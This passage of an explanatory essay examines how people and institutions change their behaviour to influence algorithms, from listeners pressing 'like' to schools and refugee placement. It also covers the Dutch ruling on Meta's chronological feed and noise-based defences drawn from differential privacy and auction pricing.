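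The player picked every song at random, whatever the listener did, so only people's beliefs differed. On a real app, someone who clicks differently soon sees different content, so researchers can't easily tell whether the content or the incentive explains her behaviour.

The team varied those beliefs in two ways. They told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Everyone then spent the first session listening as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, each participant saw one of three messages. One repeated the earlier instruction, and the other two said that the algorithm would now give more weight either to likes and dislikes or to listening time.

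| | Told that likes matter, compared with no new information | Told that listening time matters, compared with no new information | Promised recommendations, compared with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips in a song's first five seconds | No clear change | No clear change | 3.0 more |
| Use of pause, back and jump controls | No clear change | No clear change | 6.9 more |
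| Average time per song | No clear change | No clear change | About a fifth shorter |

People who heard that likes matter averaged 11.7 likes and dislikes in five minutes, compared with 6.4 for those who heard that listening time matters. The ratio is about 1.8, though the paper's abstract gives it as 1.9.

The messages also affected how many people barely used the buttons. Among participants given no new information, 15 per cent pressed like or dislike at most once. The share was 4 per cent among those told that likes matter and 23 per cent among those told that listening time matters. The promise of recommendations mainly made active people more active. It raised the share with more than 20 likes and dislikes from 6 to 17 per cent but hardly changed the share with one or none.

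### Were they just being helpful?

Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who hears that the algorithm watches likes might press the button more often just to be cooperative. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains their results:

1. The promise of recommendations contained no hint about which actions counted, but it still changed what people did. They even made more use of the pause, back and jump controls, which none of the instructions mentioned.
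2. People who heard about listening time used fewer likes, although their message did not mention likes.
3. Age groups reacted differently. The promise brought 5.6 extra fast skips from participants under 35 but only 1.3 from older ones.

The argument from the promise is the best of these, although people who expect something at the end may also just be more attentive. The argument about likes is weaker. Telling participants that the algorithm will give more weight to listening time implies that it will give less to likes, so a cooperative participant could react the same way as a strategic one. Cen and colleagues also say that people who were told about likes varied their listening time less from song to song, but that difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The two age groups clearly differed only in fast skips.

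The message about likes had about the same effect on participants who expected recommendations as on those who did not. If people pressed "like" to get better recommendations, it should have had more effect on the first group, and Cen and colleagues found the result surprising. Participants may have brought habits from Spotify, where likes do affect recommendations, or they may have been trying to help the researchers. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

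The promise had more effect on people who often use services like Spotify. They made 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for occasional users. This fits the idea that people who value recommendations more also work harder for them.

### What ten minutes of music can show

The experiment shows that beliefs about an algorithm can change behaviour even when the algorithm does nothing, and that a sentence or two can change those beliefs. The true effect may be larger, because the comparison group listened as it would on Spotify, where its members may already have been listening strategically.

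It is less clear that anyone made a sacrifice, which the definition of strategic interaction requires. Pressing "like" takes almost no effort. The shorter listening times are stronger evidence, since people who expected recommendations may have cut off songs they would have enjoyed. But they may also have been skipping songs they didn't care for, and the team did not measure enjoyment.

Real platforms seldom tell users which actions count, so users have to guess. The experiment can't show how well they guess, whether they would keep up the effort for months or whether it would get them better music. It also can't show how many people were strategic, because it compares group averages. Participants' own answers don't settle the number either. About half (53 per cent) said they had probably or definitely changed their behaviour between sessions, but the messages affected those who said they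 hadn't about as strongly as those who said they had.

### What users say they do

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants, "Do you ever try to 'talk' to your algorithm or 'hide' things from it?" They gave as examples liking a song to get similar ones and avoiding an advertisement so as not to see more like it. They then had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classed 47 per cent as clearly strategic, 28 per cent as not strategic and 25 per cent as unclear. The 47 per cent is a rough estimate, because the figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between sessions.

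Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users in the United States through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk in December 2022 and January 2023. They received 118 responses and used the 100 complete ones. They asked which actions users take "to curate the content" in their feed, a wording that presupposes they take some. About 60 per cent described at least one action.

Two surveys from 2025 used fixed answer choices. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* reports a survey that asked 100 Americans whether they had ever deliberately acted to change their own recommendations. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compares the answers of 591 people with those of language models set up to imitate them. The imitations were a poor guide to behaviour, since nearly all of them gave the answer that they used Netflix's thumbs ratings to steer recommendations, compared with about half of the people.

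| Survey | What counted | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | A written answer that clearly described strategic behaviour | 47% |
| Haupt and colleagues | Naming something they do to shape their TikTok feed | About 60% |
| *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* | Ever interacting with an item on purpose to see more like it | 68% |
| *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* | Ever avoiding an item on purpose to see less like it | 62% |
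| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | Using thumbs-up or thumbs-down to change what the app shows | TikTok 53%, Netflix 54% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | Scrolling past unwanted content faster, or treating other content differently | TikTok 51%, Netflix 31% |

The figures are similar, but they measure different things. "Ever" includes people who did it once, years ago. Pressing thumbs-up on a film you like takes almost no effort, and scrolling quickly past something you don't want takes little more. All four surveys also recruited people who are paid to answer online questionnaires, who probably know more about algorithms than most people do.

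Haupt and colleagues came closer to measuring what people give up by asking what they would do differently in a private mode, where TikTok did not record what they watched. Nine said they would watch things they now avoid to keep them from clogging their feed, and another nine said they would explore more. These people seem to be giving up videos they would enjoy. Ten more would watch content they don't want to be associated with, such as embarrassing videos, though this may have more to do with privacy than with recommendations. Most of those who gave a clear answer would change nothing, and 14 of them explained that they didn't want their feed to become less personal.

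On this evidence, perhaps one in five TikTok users gives up something to protect their feed, far fewer than the 60 per cent who say they shape it. The sample is small, and answers to a hypothetical question only imperfectly predict what people would do.

Individual accounts show that some people go to real trouble to influence what platforms infer about them. One of Cen and colleagues' participants gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated so that they would hear similar bands. Another leaves YouTube playing in an empty room to stay unpredictable. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin and found that people deliberately use signals that platforms treat as unconscious, such as swiping speed. In the paper's opening example, a design student skips Douyin videos of a kind she usually enjoys because her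 feed has become repetitive.

People also act on theories that may be wrong. Haupt and colleagues asked participants which of three videos someone should watch to be shown more sport: a beard-cutting tutorial, a song performed in a historic venue or a make-up tutorial. Most chose the beard-cutting tutorial, and more than half of all participants explained their answers to this and similar questions by whether men or women typically watch such content. People who watch a video they don't want in order to change their recommendations make a sacrifice even if the tactic fails.

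People sometimes send false signals for reasons other than improving their own feeds. Of the 100 people surveyed in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 had tried to influence what others see. Some had liked and shared posts to help small creators or fundraisers, and others had ignored sensational news so as not to spread it. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 11 per cent of TikTok users and 7 per cent of Netflix users said they watch or like things they don't much enjoy, just to be polite or to support the creator.

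### Assistants that remember

An AI assistant that remembers past conversations gives people a reason to watch what they say. Someone who mentions a health problem gets better advice today, but the assistant may bring it up for months. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They recruited only people with this experience, so the study doesn't measure how common it is.

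The incidents covered 15 kinds of information, including health, money, family conflicts and low self-esteem. Context mattered as much as subject. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that she works in tech, but not that she is looking for another job while still employed.

People who foresee the problem can leave the detail out or use a temporary chat, which adds nothing to the assistant's memory. Leaving it out means accepting worse advice now for better treatment later, much like skipping an enjoyable film to get better recommendations. But many participants realised only afterwards that the assistant had kept what they told it, and some had said more than they meant to while upset, short of sleep or drunk. Participants also had reasons for withholding information that were unrelated to steering the assistant, such as fear that a friend with access to the account would read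 the conversation.

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), a chatbot introduced itself either as a companion that would remember the user or as a stranger that would not. Participants talked to it on two days, once about loneliness and once about hobbies. When loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger. When hobbies came first, there was no significant difference in comfort, and people enjoyed the companion more. The researchers logged the messages to both chatbots, so what people believed about the system made a difference, as in the music experiment. Discomfort gives people a reason to hold back, but they may talk anyway.

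A longer trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), followed 992 people through five days of relationship advice. Some used an assistant that remembered earlier sessions, some used one with a profile of them from a survey, and the rest used one with neither. How close people felt to the assistant depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although personalisation did affect how they shared information. Participants were paid to discuss a set topic each day, so they were less free to keep quiet than ordinary users are.

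People rarely ask an assistant outright to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had asked for only 4.64 per cent of them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found explicit requests behind 84 of 2,050 memories, or 4 per cent, by searching for words such as "remember" and "forget". Holding information back or opening a temporary chat leaves no memory to count, so these figures don't show that users are naive.

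### Ratings at work

Workers have more at stake than listeners because a platform's assessment of them affects their income. Cen and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to labour markets, but they cite two accounts of workers who adapt, including a 2020 report in *Wired* about Uber drivers who changed their strategies after the company changed its rules.

For *The Invisible Cage*, a 2021 study, Hatim Rahman spent more than three years observing a freelancing platform and interviewing its users. The platform rated freelancers with an algorithm whose criteria it kept secret. Some freelancers experimented to find out what would raise their scores, while others cut back their activity. Their choice depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had recently dropped.

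A freelancer who turns down a job to protect her score gives up pay now for better offers later. She gives up more than a listener who skips a song, and she does so without knowing how the score works. Unlike a school that neglects a pupil it has already accepted, she is refusing the match itself.

### Hospitals and schools

Institutions can also respond to a public record by refusing difficult cases or by giving worse treatment to the people they accept. The two-school model predicts the second response.

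In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for bypass operations, and surgeons and hospitals appear to have responded by avoiding the hardest cases. *Is More Information Better?*, a 2003 paper by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, compared Medicare patients in those states with Medicare patients elsewhere. It found that bypass surgery shifted toward patients who were less severely ill before the operation. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

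This is strong evidence that medical providers respond to a published record, even when their response harms patients. It does not show that surgeons operated badly on purpose. A surgeon who wants a good record has a reason to treat the patients he accepts well, because each death counts against him. The schools in the two-school model can't refuse anyone and want some pupils to stay away, so they have the opposite incentive, to serve those pupils badly.

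Research on school accountability comes closer, because it concerns pupils already enrolled. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied Chicago schools after reforms that judged them by how many pupils reached a set standard. Reading and maths scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. Neal and Schanzenbach attribute this to teachers giving more attention to pupils close to the standard.

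Their results support one step in Ionescu and colleagues' argument, that schools will divide effort unequally among their own pupils when the record rewards it. But Chicago's schools were trying to look better and did not need anyone to stay away. Their weakest pupils got less help because helping them was unlikely to change the count. Under rules like these, a school that neglected a pupil who could have passed would damage its rating, so deliberate neglect would harm the school more than it does in the two-school model.

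Neither study tests whether a school would let a pupil do badly so that others like her go elsewhere, and Ionescu and colleagues don't test that prediction on data from real schools. A district could test it by introducing a recommender in some areas before others and following the pupils already enrolled. If the prediction is right, results should fall among expensive pupils at schools whose future applicants will use the tool, but not among cheap pupils at the same schools. The drop should be largest at schools that can easily fill their places, since they have least to lose by putting people off.

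For refugees, researchers would compare towns whose results feed the placement algorithm with similar towns whose results do not. They would need to record the help each town provides as well as employment, because a town can offer less help with language or housing without any immediate change in how many refugees find work.

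## What it costs to ignore interaction history

If a system ignored what happened after earlier matches, schools would have no reason to neglect pupils, and film fans would have no reason to hide a taste for comedy. Such a system would also be easy to build, but designers seldom choose it because past behaviour is a good guide to what will suit people. And participants may not believe a designer who promises to ignore the past.

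### A shop front without personal data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, reports an experiment with 555,800 customers of Alibaba, China's largest online shopping platform. One group saw the usual home page, with recommendations based on each customer's demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. The other group saw recommendations based only on information about products and sellers.

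People in the second group clicked on recommended products 75 per cent less often, and the value of their purchases fell by 81 per cent, according to a summary by USC Marshall (2023), Sun's business school at the time. The second figure probably covers only purchases that began with a recommendation, not everything they bought on the site. The experiment changed only the home page, and customers of such platforms also find products by searching, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*.

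Without personal data, the algorithm recommended a narrower range of products, and niche sellers lost more than well-known ones. Browsing and purchases fell most among women, people in smaller towns and new customers. The drop among new customers is surprising, since they have the least history to lose. Perhaps they depend more on the home page because they don't yet know what the site sells.

Ignoring only clicks and purchases would probably cause a smaller loss than the experiment did, because the experiment also removed demographics, which nobody can change by clicking. A team that had to work without personal data for years might also find better substitutes. The change didn't necessarily make the home page interaction-proof for sellers, who are returning agents too. If the product information included past sales, sellers could still manipulate that record.

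### Feeds in order of posting

Social media platforms can ignore clicks by showing posts in chronological order. Guess and colleagues tried this with consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. According to the abstract in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

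Less time on Facebook is a loss for Facebook, but not necessarily for the user. The listener in the earlier example spent longer with the singer who distracted her, even though she wanted calm music. The Alibaba figures are easier to read as a loss for customers, since people who stop clicking on recommended products are probably no longer seeing ones they want.

### Work for refugees

Better placement can help refugees find work. In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) used the records of refugees already placed in the United States and Switzerland to train a separate model for each location, predicting who would find work there. An algorithm then assigned families to locations to maximise the average chance that at least one member would find a job, without sending any location more cases than it had actually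 received.

| | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees in the records | 33,782 | 22,159 |
| Test group | 919 who arrived in the third quarter of 2016 | 888 who arrived in 2013 |
| Date at which employment counts | 90 days after arrival | End of the third calendar year |
| Employed under the actual placement | 34% | 15% |
| Predicted under the algorithm's placement | 48% | 26% |

These gains are forecasts, because the algorithm did not move anyone. The same models were used to choose the placements and to estimate their results, which can make the gains look too large. Suppose a refugee has a 34 per cent chance of finding work in each of ten towns, but the model's estimate for each town is randomly 5 points too high or 5 points too low. At least one estimate will almost certainly be 39 per cent. The algorithm picks a town with that estimate, and the forecast shows a gain of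 5 points although the refugee's chances haven't changed.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) demonstrates the problem using simulated refugees based on the US case. No placement policy could raise employment in this simulation, but every evaluation that relied on the prediction models reported a gain.

*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-estimates the US gains with several other methods. One method uses only the refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and weights their actual employment outcomes to represent the whole group. This avoids the bias, but the estimates are noisy because so few refugees qualify. If chance alone had decided the placements in the 2018 test group, only about 40 of the 919 refugees would have gone to the algorithm's choice.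 The new estimates are reassuringly consistent with the original ones, but a trial gives better evidence.

The Swiss trial, reported in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, ran from January 2020 to June 2023. A computer randomly assigned each case a recommendation from either GeoMatch or a random draw among Switzerland's 26 regions, called cantons. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which kind a case had received, and officers followed about 97 per cent of the recommendations. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton and nationality, so the algorithm could not send more people to places with plenty of jobs.

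The randomly placed group worked in 22.3 per cent of the months in their first three years. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to 4.3. The benefit grew over time. Three years after placement, 47.7 per cent of the randomly placed cases had at least one adult in work, and the algorithm raised this by 5.2 percentage points.

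For individual refugees, the gain at three years was 4.6 points, less than half of the 11 points that Bansak and colleagues had predicted in 2018. Their forecast had assumed that the algorithm would have more freedom than it had in the trial. Without nationality quotas, for example, the algorithm could have sent more people to cantons where they already spoke the language. Forecasts for the policy used in the trial were closer to the results. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the predicted gain in months worked was 3.0 points, and the actual gain was 3.9.

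An extra month of work is worth about 1,950 Swiss francs to the government in lower support payments and higher contributions and taxes. Over three years, the government gains roughly 1,300 francs per adult after subtracting running costs of 50 francs, but not the cost of developing the tool. A government that ignored history to keep cantons honest would give up about that much, and refugees would lose earnings.

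The trial did not test whether cantons changed how they treated refugees. The cantons had less to gain from neglect than the schools in the two-school model, because the quotas fixed how many refugees each canton received, and neglect could at most have changed which refugees those were.

### Promising not to look

Suppose a district accepts these drawbacks and promises never to use schools' results to match pupils. It will be tempted to break the promise as soon as it has useful results, and schools know this.

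Economists have studied a similar problem in planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. They call this the ratchet effect, because targets go up more easily than they come down. Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above target, and the planner adds half of any excess to the next target. One extra unit this year then raises next year's target by 0.5, the following year's by 0.25, and so on. At β = 0.8, the bonuses lost later are worth

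0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8² × 0.25 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.67

The manager therefore keeps only a third of the bonus for an extra unit and has much less reason to produce it.

Weitzman took the rule for raising targets as given. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) explained why a planner would raise targets. In its model, the planner sets new terms after seeing how a firm has performed and cannot commit to ignoring what it has learned. A productive firm may therefore hide how productive it is.

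The same thing can happen with schools. Suppose a district has two schools with one place each, and one easy pupil and one hard pupil arrive in each of two years. One school employs a specialist who can raise a hard pupil's score to 100, while hard pupils at the other always score 80. The district doesn't know which school has the specialist, so it assigns the pupils by tossing a coin and promises to do the same next year whatever the results.

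As in the earlier example with support staff, an easy pupil is worth 100 to a school, while a hard pupil is worth 65 if the school prepares her and 50 if it does not. Suppose β is 0.9 and the school with the specialist gets the hard pupil in the first year.

If the school trusts the promise, it prepares her, because this brings in 15 more now and changes nothing later. But the district can then tell from her score of 100 where the specialist works. Next year's hard pupil would also score 100 there, compared with an average of 90 under the coin toss. To keep the promise, an official would have to tell that pupil's parents that the district knows which school would help their daughter but may not send her there.

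Now suppose the school expects the district to give in. If the school prepares the first pupil, it gets another hard pupil next year, for a total of 65 + 0.9 × 65 = 123.5. If it neglects her, the district learns nothing from her score of 80, since a school without a specialist would have produced the same score. The district tosses the coin again, so next year's pupil is worth 82.5 to the school on average. The school's total is then 50 + 0.9 × 82.5 = 124.25, slightly more than if it had prepared her.

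| | First hard pupil's score | Second hard pupil's average score | School's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school trusts the promise and the district keeps it | 100 | 90 | 139.25 |
| The school trusts the promise and the district breaks it | 100 | 100 | 123.5 |
| The school does not trust the promise | 80 | 90 | 124.25 |

The district wants to use the results to help the second pupil. When the school foresees this, the first pupil loses 20 points, the second gains nothing, and the school is 15 worse off than if it could have trusted the promise.

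With these numbers, the first school gains from neglect only if β is above about 0.86, because the district realises that a school with the specialist may score low on purpose. A district that took the score at face value would conclude that the specialist worked at the other school and send the second hard pupil there. The first school would then be sure of an easy pupil, so it would gain from neglect at any β above about 0.43. The recommender in the two-school model also takes records at face value.

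A district that expects to make similar promises in future has a reason to keep this one. But the superintendent who makes the promise may have left by the time it becomes inconvenient to keep. Deleting the exam results would be more convincing than a promise, but pupils need them, and other parents will hear about them anyway.

### Why a freeze gets harder to keep

A frozen training set also depends on a promise to ignore everything that happens after a certain date. The temptation to break that promise grows as the data get older, because schools hire new teachers and drop courses, and families lose more each year by relying on the old record.

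Suppose everyone expects the district to give in after five years and to use all results up to then permanently. As before, the school loses 15 now if it neglects a pupil, and one bad result improves its intake by g in every year in which the system uses that result. At β = 0.8, a bad result in the first year of the freeze is worth about 1.6g, so the school gains from neglect if g is above about 9.2. By the fifth year, the threshold falls to 3.75, the same as just before a permanent freeze. The incentive to neglect pupils therefore grows as the end of the freeze approaches. The district could remove this incentive by leaving out the results from the frozen years, but those are the recent results it wanted.

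The Swiss trial suggests that historical data can quickly become less useful. The algorithm had no detectable benefit for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, but it raised the share of months worked by 3.9 percentage points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. The team had not planned this comparison, and the evidence for a difference between the two periods is only moderately strong. The pandemic could plausibly explain the difference, because the models had learned from earlier arrivals and many of the jobs that refugees usually take, such as restaurant and hotel work, disappeared for a while.

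The team retrained the models about every three months during the trial, but this did not solve the problem because the models predicted employment over three years. Nobody could know the three-year result of someone placed in 2020 until 2023, so data can be out of date even without a freeze.

For most of the trial, the models learned only from people placed before it began, yet they still helped later arrivals. This setup is close to Ionescu and colleagues' example of a system that uses only history from before the algorithm. The data were not completely frozen, because a canton's conduct after 2020 could still affect the results of people who had arrived in 2018 or 2019. But the trial suggests that old data can remain useful for several years if conditions return to roughly what they were.

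The people who build these systems want to keep updating them. In 2018, Bansak and colleagues presented the algorithm's ability to adapt over time as an advantage, and the trial report recommends retraining as conditions change. If designers regard updates as good practice, participants have little reason to believe that a system will stay frozen permanently.

### A legal right to a feed without profiling

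A law can make such a promise more credible. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as her interests. Under Article 27, users must be able to easily find where to choose between such options. The platform may still make the profiled version the default.

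Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed, but it was hard to find, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed when users closed and reopened them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued the platforms' owner, Meta. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the option easier to reach. Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* that the court considered the constant switching back a "dark pattern", a design that wears people down until they stop choosing for themselves.

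According to Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. A court extended the original two-week deadline to the end of December, and Meta made the changes for most users on 6 January 2026. About 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

Meta also appealed, but before the hearing it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would contest that finding in separate proceedings. On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders. It left the penalty for non-compliance at €100,000 a day but raised the maximum from €5 million to €10 million, because Meta would have reached the old limit too soon (after 50 days of non-compliance).

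Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri notes that if Meta wins, Dutch users may again get the same feed as the rest of the EU. In August 2026, after months of testing the apps, Bits of Freedom reported in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that Meta now seemed to be complying with all the orders.

The testing was difficult because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different versions to different people. The group sometimes couldn't tell whether it was looking at an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order. Outsiders would find it even harder to check that a complicated ranking ignored people's clicks. A chronological feed is easier to check because anyone can look at the times on the posts.

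### Does a chronological feed remove the incentive?

Bits of Freedom (2026) describes the alternative feed as showing posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. If a user watches a silly video to the end, the feed will not fill up with more like it, so she has no reason to skip one she would enjoy.

However, the feed depends on which accounts she has followed, and that list is a record of her past choices. Strictly speaking, the feed is therefore not interaction-proof, for the same reason that an app with a working "like" button is not. But following an account takes hardly any effort, and she can unfollow it whenever she wants.

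The list may also preserve some of the profiled feed's influence. In a 2023 experiment with 4,965 active US users of X, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed shifted political opinions to the right. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that the effects persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. The study with Meta had found that switching off the algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes, and PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that the X team suspected earlier exposure had already had a lasting effect. This could happen if people find accounts through the algorithm and keep following them after they switch it off.

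Article 38 gives a user a feed that doesn't use her profile, but it does not stop the platform from recording her clicks and using them elsewhere. If she expects to return to the profiled feed, she may still be careful about what she watches. This makes the Dutch order more important than it may seem, because the app kept putting users back in the profiled feed, where any data it had collected from them in the meantime could affect what they saw. A user has less to worry about if her choice of feed lasts.

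The law also allows feeds that depend on other people's clicks. A list of the most-liked posts in the country could meet the requirement without profiling anyone. Each like would affect the ranking only slightly, but an organised group could push a post up the list. Creators would also have a reason to design posts for likes. In a chronological feed, they can gain by posting more often, but only because newer posts appear first. The feed doesn't use a record of how people reacted to earlier posts.

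### How many people choose it?

Fabbri leaves open whether people who get more control over their feeds will use it. The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. In August 2025, two years after the law began to apply to them, the Commission invited bids for research that would include measuring how often users switch to a recommender without profiling, one of the law's main options.

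There are reasons to expect a low number. People must actively select the chronological feed, and Bits of Freedom complained that Meta's version removed some essential functions. The appeal court did not consider that complaint because the group had not attached a claim to it. Haupt and colleagues' survey of TikTok users also suggested that many people like personalised feeds.

Researchers with access to Meta's data could use the Dutch order to test how much the design matters. The order applies only in the Netherlands, so they could compare Dutch users with Belgian ones before and after January 2026. If many more Dutch users chose the chronological feed once the app remembered their choice, the earlier low uptake would have been due more to the design than to people's wishes. If hardly any did, most users would still be in the profiled feed and have the same reasons as before to be careful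 about what they click.

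## Using history while limiting the gain from gaming

A district can keep using schools' results if it limits how much a school gains by neglecting a pupil. Ideally, the school would lose more than it gains from the neglect, or the gain would at least be so small that few schools would bother.

### How much one interaction can change

Suppose that a school's payoff in any round lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that what it does with one pupil can change the probability of any event in a later round's match by at most ε, a small number. The school then gains at most ε in each later round, so its total discounted gain is at most

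ε(β + β² + β³ + …) = εβ/(1 − β)

With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.9, this is 0.009, less than a hundredth of the highest payoff from one pupil.

The limit covers a school that departs from truthful conduct once and is truthful afterwards. A school that departs in every round can gain each time, but its total gain is at most εβ/(1 − β)², or 0.09 in this case. That is small compared with the maximum of 10 that a school can earn in total at this discount factor.

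A system with such a limit is approximately interaction-proof, but small attacks may still benefit the attacker. In the two-school model, a school that attacks at level l gives up l/4, so if it can gain at most 0.009, it has no reason to attack above level 0.036. An attack at level 0.01 gives up only 0.0025 and might be worthwhile. An expensive student could therefore lose up to 3.6 per cent of her outcome, which a district might accept in return for a useful recommender.

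The recommender in the two-school model falls far short of this standard. There ε is ¼ even for the smallest attack, so the limit on the gain is 2.25. That is too high to rule out any attack, since even a full attack means giving up only 0.25.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect people whose details are in a database, can supply a small ε. Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, use it to protect a seller from bidders who plan ahead. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one entry and any set of possible outputs,

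probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other + δ

For small ε, e^ε is about 1 + ε, so if ε is 0.001 and δ is negligible, changing one pupil's result can shift the probability of any set of recommendations by at most about 0.001. The guarantee also covers anything someone later computes from the output without going back to the data, so a district could run deferred acceptance on rankings that families based on private forecasts.

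Such algorithms must be randomized. When one pupil's result changes the answer of a rule without randomness, the probability of the new answer jumps from 0 to 1, however small the change in the result. A recommender that simply ranks schools by their records has this problem, even if it averages over many pupils.

Adding noise makes the recommender respond gradually to attacks. Suppose the recommender in the two-school model averages each school's last 100 results with expensive students, then adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ before comparing the schools. An attack at level l lowers the average by l/100. This changes the probability that the noisy average falls in any given range by at most about 0.4 × (l/100)/σ.

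An expensive student is worth 0.75 less to a school than a cheap one, so at β = 0.9 the attack gains at most

9 × 0.75 × 0.4 × l/(100σ) = 0.027l/σ

The attacking school loses 0.25l. Both amounts are proportional to l, so if σ is at least 0.11, no attack at any level gives a net gain while the other school is truthful. This result is stronger than the general limit, which did not rule out gains from small attacks.

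This much noise makes the recommendations less accurate. The recommender would correctly order two schools about 90 per cent of the time if their averages differ by 0.2, but only about 63 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.05. With 1,000 students in each average instead of 100, noise of 0.011 would be enough, and the recommender would almost always order both pairs of schools correctly.

Few schools have taught 1,000 pupils with the same learning disability. So the families who most need advice tailored to their child would get the least reliable advice, unless the district gave them less protection against neglect.

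### Learning prices from patient buyers

Researchers have worked out this trade-off most fully for online advertising. A website may sell space to the same advertiser thousands of times a day, often with no other bidder, so its income depends on the minimum price it sets. It wants to learn from past sales how much the advertiser will pay. But an advertiser who knows this can refuse good offers to bring later prices down, much as a school neglects a pupil to change which pupils it gets later.

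In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study a buyer who values an item at between 0 and 1. They compare the seller's income with what it would earn by charging a truthful buyer the best fixed price. They prove that for any pricing algorithm, some buyer causes a shortfall of at least one twelfth of her "horizon", the sum of the weights she gives to each round.

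At β = 0.9 the horizon is about 10, so the lower bound on the shortfall is only about 0.83, which is trivial over 10,000 sales. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, the horizon is 10,000 and the shortfall is at least 833. A seller facing such a buyer can't bring its worst-case average loss per sale below one twelfth, however long it learns.

The seller can still learn what the buyer is willing to pay if it chooses prices at random, regardless of her answers, because she then has no reason to lie. But when it starts to use what it has learned, a buyer who doesn't discount the future can change her answers to cancel the seller's advantage. This happens even though the seller in this model announces its algorithm in advance and keeps to it, whereas the district's problem in the ratchet example was a broken promise.

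Sellers can do much better against impatient buyers. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) summarises results for a buyer whose value for the item never changes. If she discounts the future, the best algorithms have a shortfall that grows only as log log T, where T is the number of sales. Before multiplying by a constant, log log T is about 2.6 for a million sales and 3.0 for a billion. The algorithm in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) reaches this rate without ever lowering its price, so refusing to buy may hold off a price increase but can't lower the price.

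Huang and colleagues allow bidders to differ from day to day and their values to change. They first show that a seller can do badly with a simple rule, charging whichever price would have earned the most from past bids. If the price is 0.5, a bidder who values the item at 0.4 won't buy it, so he can bid 0 without losing anything and pull down later prices. A bidder who wants to buy will bid exactly the asking price, however much more the item is worth to him. These bids may push the price close to zero.

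Their algorithm discourages large lies by picking the price at random with a small probability α. Anyone who bids far from his true value then risks missing a bargain or paying too much, and a bid more than 2α from that value loses the bidder at least α³/2 on average. The rest of the time, the algorithm adds noise to the total that each price would have earned so far and charges the price with the highest noisy total.

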